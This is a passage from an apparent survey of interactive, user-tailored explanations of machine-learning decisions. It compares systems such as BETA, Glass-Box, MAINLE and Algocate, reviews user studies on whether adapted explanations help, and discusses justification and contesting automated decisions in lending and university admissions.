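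BETA looks for the rule set $R$ that solves

$$\underset{R}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \sum_{i=1}^{5} \lambda_i f_i(R) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{size}(R) \leq \epsilon_1,\ \ \mathrm{maxwidth}(R) \leq \epsilon_2,\ \ \mathrm{numdsets}(R) \leq \epsilon_3$$

The five scores $f_i$ reward agreement with the black box, coverage of the population, short rules and two kinds of non-overlap, and the weights $\lambda_i$ set their relative importance. The limits $\epsilon_1$, $\epsilon_2$ and $\epsilon_3$ cap the number of rules, the number of conditions in any part of a rule, and the number of groups. Lakkaraju and colleagues expect an end user to set these limits, a task that suits an engineer better than a patient.

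Sokol and Flach's program, Glass-Box, explains loan decisions by voice or chat and lets the user steer the explanation. If the user asks "Why?", it returns the shortest counterfactual it can find. The user can then ask for a counterfactual that leaves a particular feature, such as age, unchanged, or for one that changes a particular feature. They can also make up an applicant and ask what the decision would be.

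Sokol and Flach distinguish a conversation from programs that let people click through charts but not change what the explanation covers, and from a choice made once, before the program computes anything. Choosing a focus, a profile and an objective is a one-off choice unless the explainee can revise it after seeing the answer. However, their Glass-Box system has an easier task than IBEX. It reads its answers directly from a decision tree, so they are always true to the model, whereas IBEX has to infer them from inputs and outputs.

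Sokol and Flach cite Henin and Le Métayer's earlier generic framework and describe its three steps as sampling, generation and interaction. *Explanation from Specification* (Naik and Turán, 2020) cites the 2019 version as one of several taxonomies. It proposes that users specify what kind of explanation they want, and that a designer then builds a method to provide it or shows that this is impossible. A chemist, for example, might want to know which part of a molecule led to its classification. This approach can produce kinds of explanation that existing sets of options don't include, but each new kind needs a specialist. Both pairs of researchers knew of the framework, but their citations don't show that they built on it. Sokol and Flach were already demonstrating Glass-Box in 2018, and Naik and Turán took their main idea from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen.

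### What language models can take over

Language models let people ask for an explanation in their own words. Serafim, Férrer Filho and colleagues use them in *MAINLE*, a system that divides the work among four agents:

- The Parser asks the user for the case and its classification until it has every value it needs.
- The Explainer fits a decision tree that imitates the black box around that case. It also finds the rule behind the classification and the changes that would reverse it.
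- The Translator puts all this into words.
- The Simplifier shortens the text for non-experts and answers follow-up questions.

In the version they tested, language models ran every agent except the Explainer, which uses an existing method called LORE.

MAINLE can interpret a request and adjust the wording of the answer, whereas IBEX relied on structured requests for both. MAINLE can also handle requests that IBEX's profiles cannot express, such as a doctor's request for an explanation to read to a patient. But Henin and Le Métayer's framework allows the person's objective to affect the sampling, while MAINLE does not use the objective when querying the black box. Its explanations therefore start from the same tree whether someone wants to challenge a decision or get a better result next time.

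Bello and colleagues also use a language model for the final wording. In their three-level framework, technical methods produce an explanation, experts question and refine it, and a language model then puts it into terms the public can follow. These levels are stages in making an explanation, whereas IBEX's layers are different ways of asking for one. Bello and colleagues illustrate the framework with loan decisions and have not tested it on users.

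In one of these illustrations, a rejected applicant with an income of $28,000 asks what would have happened with a higher income. GPT-4 replies that an income of around $50,000 might no longer count against the applicant, and offers to run a simulation. This is a reasonable guess, but a single query to the black box would have given the actual answer. A sample conversation with MAINLE has the same weakness. A user asks how the system would classify a flower if its sepals were narrow, and MAINLE replies that it could be either of two other species, depending on the other measurements, which the user had already supplied.

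Both examples come from old models. A current model could run the query itself if given access to the black box. Without that access, it would still be guessing, and its better writing would only make the guess more convincing.

Even with access, a fluent explanation can misrepresent the model. MAINLE imitates the black box with a tree and then describes the tree in text, and either step may introduce errors. If the tree matched the black box in 90% of cases and the text described the tree correctly in 90%, the text could be right about the black box in as few as 80%. Serafim and colleagues acknowledge that the tree could be inaccurate, and they leave the effect of simplification on fidelity to future work. They also note that the Simplifier has no information about the original model and treats the tree as if it were that model. The text would therefore not warn readers that the tree is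 only an imitation.

In a safer design, the language model would turn a question into explicit settings and show them to the explainee, and an ordinary program would query the black box. IBEX's structured requests would suit this design because their meaning is fixed in advance.

In *A Multi-level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agents*, Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2026) explain software agents whose programs explicitly represent beliefs, desires and intentions. Instead of surrogates, they use logs of the agent's internal events, which an outsider studying a black box does not have. The framework gives developers explanations in terms of the programming language, designers in terms of goals and intentions, and end users in terms of the task. The prototype covers only the developer and designer levels. The end-user level is probably harder to build because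 someone has to supply knowledge of each field in which the agents work.

Neither Yan and colleagues nor Serafim and colleagues cite Henin and Le Métayer, so the similarities are not evidence of influence.

### Do adapted explanations help people?

Serafim and colleagues asked 25 people with varying knowledge of machine learning to rate MAINLE's detailed and simplified explanations of the same classification. The first two columns of figures show average ratings on a scale of 1 to 5, and the others show how many people rated each version higher.

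| Criterion | Detailed | Simplified | Preferred detailed | Preferred simplified | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids jargon | 3.1 | 4.0 | 5 | 12 | 8 |
| Simplicity | 2.8 | 4.4 | 1 | 18 | 6 |
| Completeness | 3.4 | 3.1 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Conciseness | 3.0 | 3.9 | 5 | 15 | 5 |

As expected, people found the simplified text simpler. The study does not show whether they understood the classifier any better, because they were not asked to predict what it would do. It also provides little evidence about tailoring, because the Simplifier was aimed at non-experts in general.

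Serafim and colleagues also had four language models judge the explanations, but these judgements are hard to trust. GPT-4o rated the simplified versions higher for completeness on average (4.1 against 3.4), but when asked which version was more complete, it chose the detailed one in 22 of 25 cases. Gemini 2.0 was inconsistent in the opposite direction.

People can also misjudge how well they understand an explanation. For the thesis *Explainability for Machine Learning Models*, Delaunay (2024) recruited 280 people online and showed them predictions about either obesity or criminal reoffending. Each topic had seven groups of 20. Six saw rules, feature weights or counterfactuals, as either text or graphics, and the seventh saw no explanation. Participants rated their understanding and marked the features they thought had driven each prediction. Delaunay compared the marked features with those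 in the explanation and found no correlation between perceived and actual understanding.

Participants' performance depended heavily on the type of explanation. For obesity, the median precision with rules was 0.9, meaning about 90% of the features a typical participant marked were in the explanation. With counterfactuals it was about 0.3, no better than without an explanation. This comparison is a little unfair to counterfactuals, which are meant to show what would change a result, not to list everything that contributed to it. The best format also depended on the type of explanation. For obesity, people identified more of the important features from text than from graphics when they saw rules or feature weights, but more from graphics when they saw counterfactuals, so a program that always gave lay users a chart would often be using the less effective format.

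The closest thing to a test of tailoring is Lakkaraju and colleagues' study of BETA, which measured how well people could answer questions about a neural network that diagnosed depression. They showed 33 people rules from BETA or one of two other methods, and asked each person five questions. Those with BETA's rules answered 94.5% correctly, taking about 160 seconds per question. Another 11 people saw rules that the researchers had customised for each question, such as rules that grouped people by smoking when the question was about a smoker. They answered 98.3% correctly, taking about 78 seconds per question.

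With 11 people answering five questions each, the gain in accuracy is only about two answers. The saving in time is more impressive, but the researchers chose the relevant features for the participants. In practice, explainees would have to know which features to ask about, or a program would have to infer them from the request.

None of these studies directly tested IBEX's central idea. Such a test would give some people an explanation suited to their stated objective and others an equally good explanation meant for a different objective, then measure whether the first group did better at achieving their objectives.

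### From explanation to justification

Suppose a bank's program rejects everyone who lives in a certain district. The rule "reject if the applicant lives there" describes those decisions perfectly. An applicant who reads it knows why the bank turned them down, but has no reason to think the bank was right.

Henin and Le Métayer address this problem in *A framework to contest and justify algorithmic decisions* (2021) and *Beyond explainability* (2022). *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) discusses both works. For Henin and Le Métayer, explaining a system means giving knowledge about it, while justifying its result means judging that result against something outside the system, such as a law or an ethical norm. Fidelity therefore cannot measure how good a justification is.

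The 2021 framework includes Algocate, an interactive tool that produces evidence for and against a decision based on norms. For example, the bank's applicant could appeal to a norm against discrimination, and the bank could appeal to one that requires it to limit its losses. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!*, consider the idea sound but hard to implement, because someone must write all the relevant norms in formal logic and rank the strength of the arguments. In the bank's case, people would disagree about that ranking.

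Tajouri and colleagues accept the distinction between explanation and justification but object that a justification need not rely on outside norms. They think its purpose is to win the other person's agreement through argument. It can appeal to technical standards, norms or values that the person shares, or it can emerge from a real discussion.

They apply this to university admissions in France, where the Parcoursup platform matches school leavers with courses and regional education authorities receive about 23,000 appeals a year. Parcoursup's designers point out that it complies with the law, but most rejected applicants do not dispute this. They believe a good student deserves a place on their chosen course, so legality does not answer their complaint. Many want to talk to someone, but a single department can receive 500 to 1,000 requests for reasons, and universities often send standard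 replies.

The case shows why a norm may fail to persuade, but agreement is also a difficult standard, because some applicants will reject even excellent reasons for turning them down. Tajouri and colleagues therefore ask for reasons that a reasonable person could accept despite disliking the result. This standard does not specify who decides what is reasonable, whereas a court can check a decision against a written norm. They also base their analysis on existing accounts of the admissions system and have not tested better justifications on applicants.

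A persuasive justification can also be false. Tajouri and colleagues describe a company that automatically rejects job applicants from outside one wealthy neighbourhood and says it wants to support the local economy. Its real aim could be to exclude poorer applicants. With black-box methods, a few test applications from equally close but poorer streets could show whether distance was really the criterion, but not whether hiring locally is a good enough reason to reject anyone.

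### What it takes to overturn a decision

Freiesleben, Meding and König ask what evidence should, by an organisation's own standards, make it reverse a decision, as well as whether the decision seems acceptable. For instance, a bank that wants to lend to people who will repay should reverse a rejection if the applicant can show that they would probably repay.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that counterfactuals, LIME and Anchors cannot provide enough evidence on their own that a particular decision is wrong. Suppose a bank rejects an applicant, and a counterfactual shows that it would have accepted an almost identical one. If the two ought to get the same decision, one of the decisions must be wrong, but it could be the acceptance. And sometimes similar people should get different decisions, as when one is 17 and the other is 18 and old enough to sign a loan contract. The researchers prove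 similar results for LIME and Anchors. At best, a conflict between the explanation and a sound intuition shows that the model is wrong somewhere near the person's case.

They identify three kinds of stronger evidence. One is disagreement among equally good models. If a bank could have used any of 100 such models, and 60 would reject an applicant while 40 would accept, then at least 40 are wrong, so a model chosen at random from the 100 has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about that applicant. An outsider cannot detect this disagreement by querying only the model in use, so the bank would have to train the others and disclose the results.

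Another kind of evidence is an error in the person's data that changes the decision. To find one, people need to see their data and query the system with corrected values, so black-box access is still useful. A third kind is relevant information that the system never considered, such as early drafts that a student accused of cheating might produce. No explanation of the system could contain these drafts, because they were never among its inputs.

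Freiesleben and colleagues say that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, arguably already gives people rights to such evidence. But its right to contest covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. For heart allocation, that right would therefore depend on whether the score alone determines the decision or a doctor makes it.

Explanations can still help people challenge decisions. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that an error near someone's case can be a starting point. An explanation can also show people which entries in their file to check, as with the heart patient whose year of birth might be wrong. The wrong entry would be the grounds for reversing the decision, but the patient might never have found it without the explanation.

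An explanation can provide even more direct evidence of discrimination. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave ethical objections aside, so their results do not rule this out. Glass-Box, for instance, flags a decision as unfair if changing a protected attribute, such as gender, would reverse it. If the law forbids the bank to use gender, such a counterfactual is evidence about this applicant's own case, not just a similar one. Failing to find such a counterfactual does not clear the bank, because the program could still discriminate through something correlated with gender, such as a history of part-time work.
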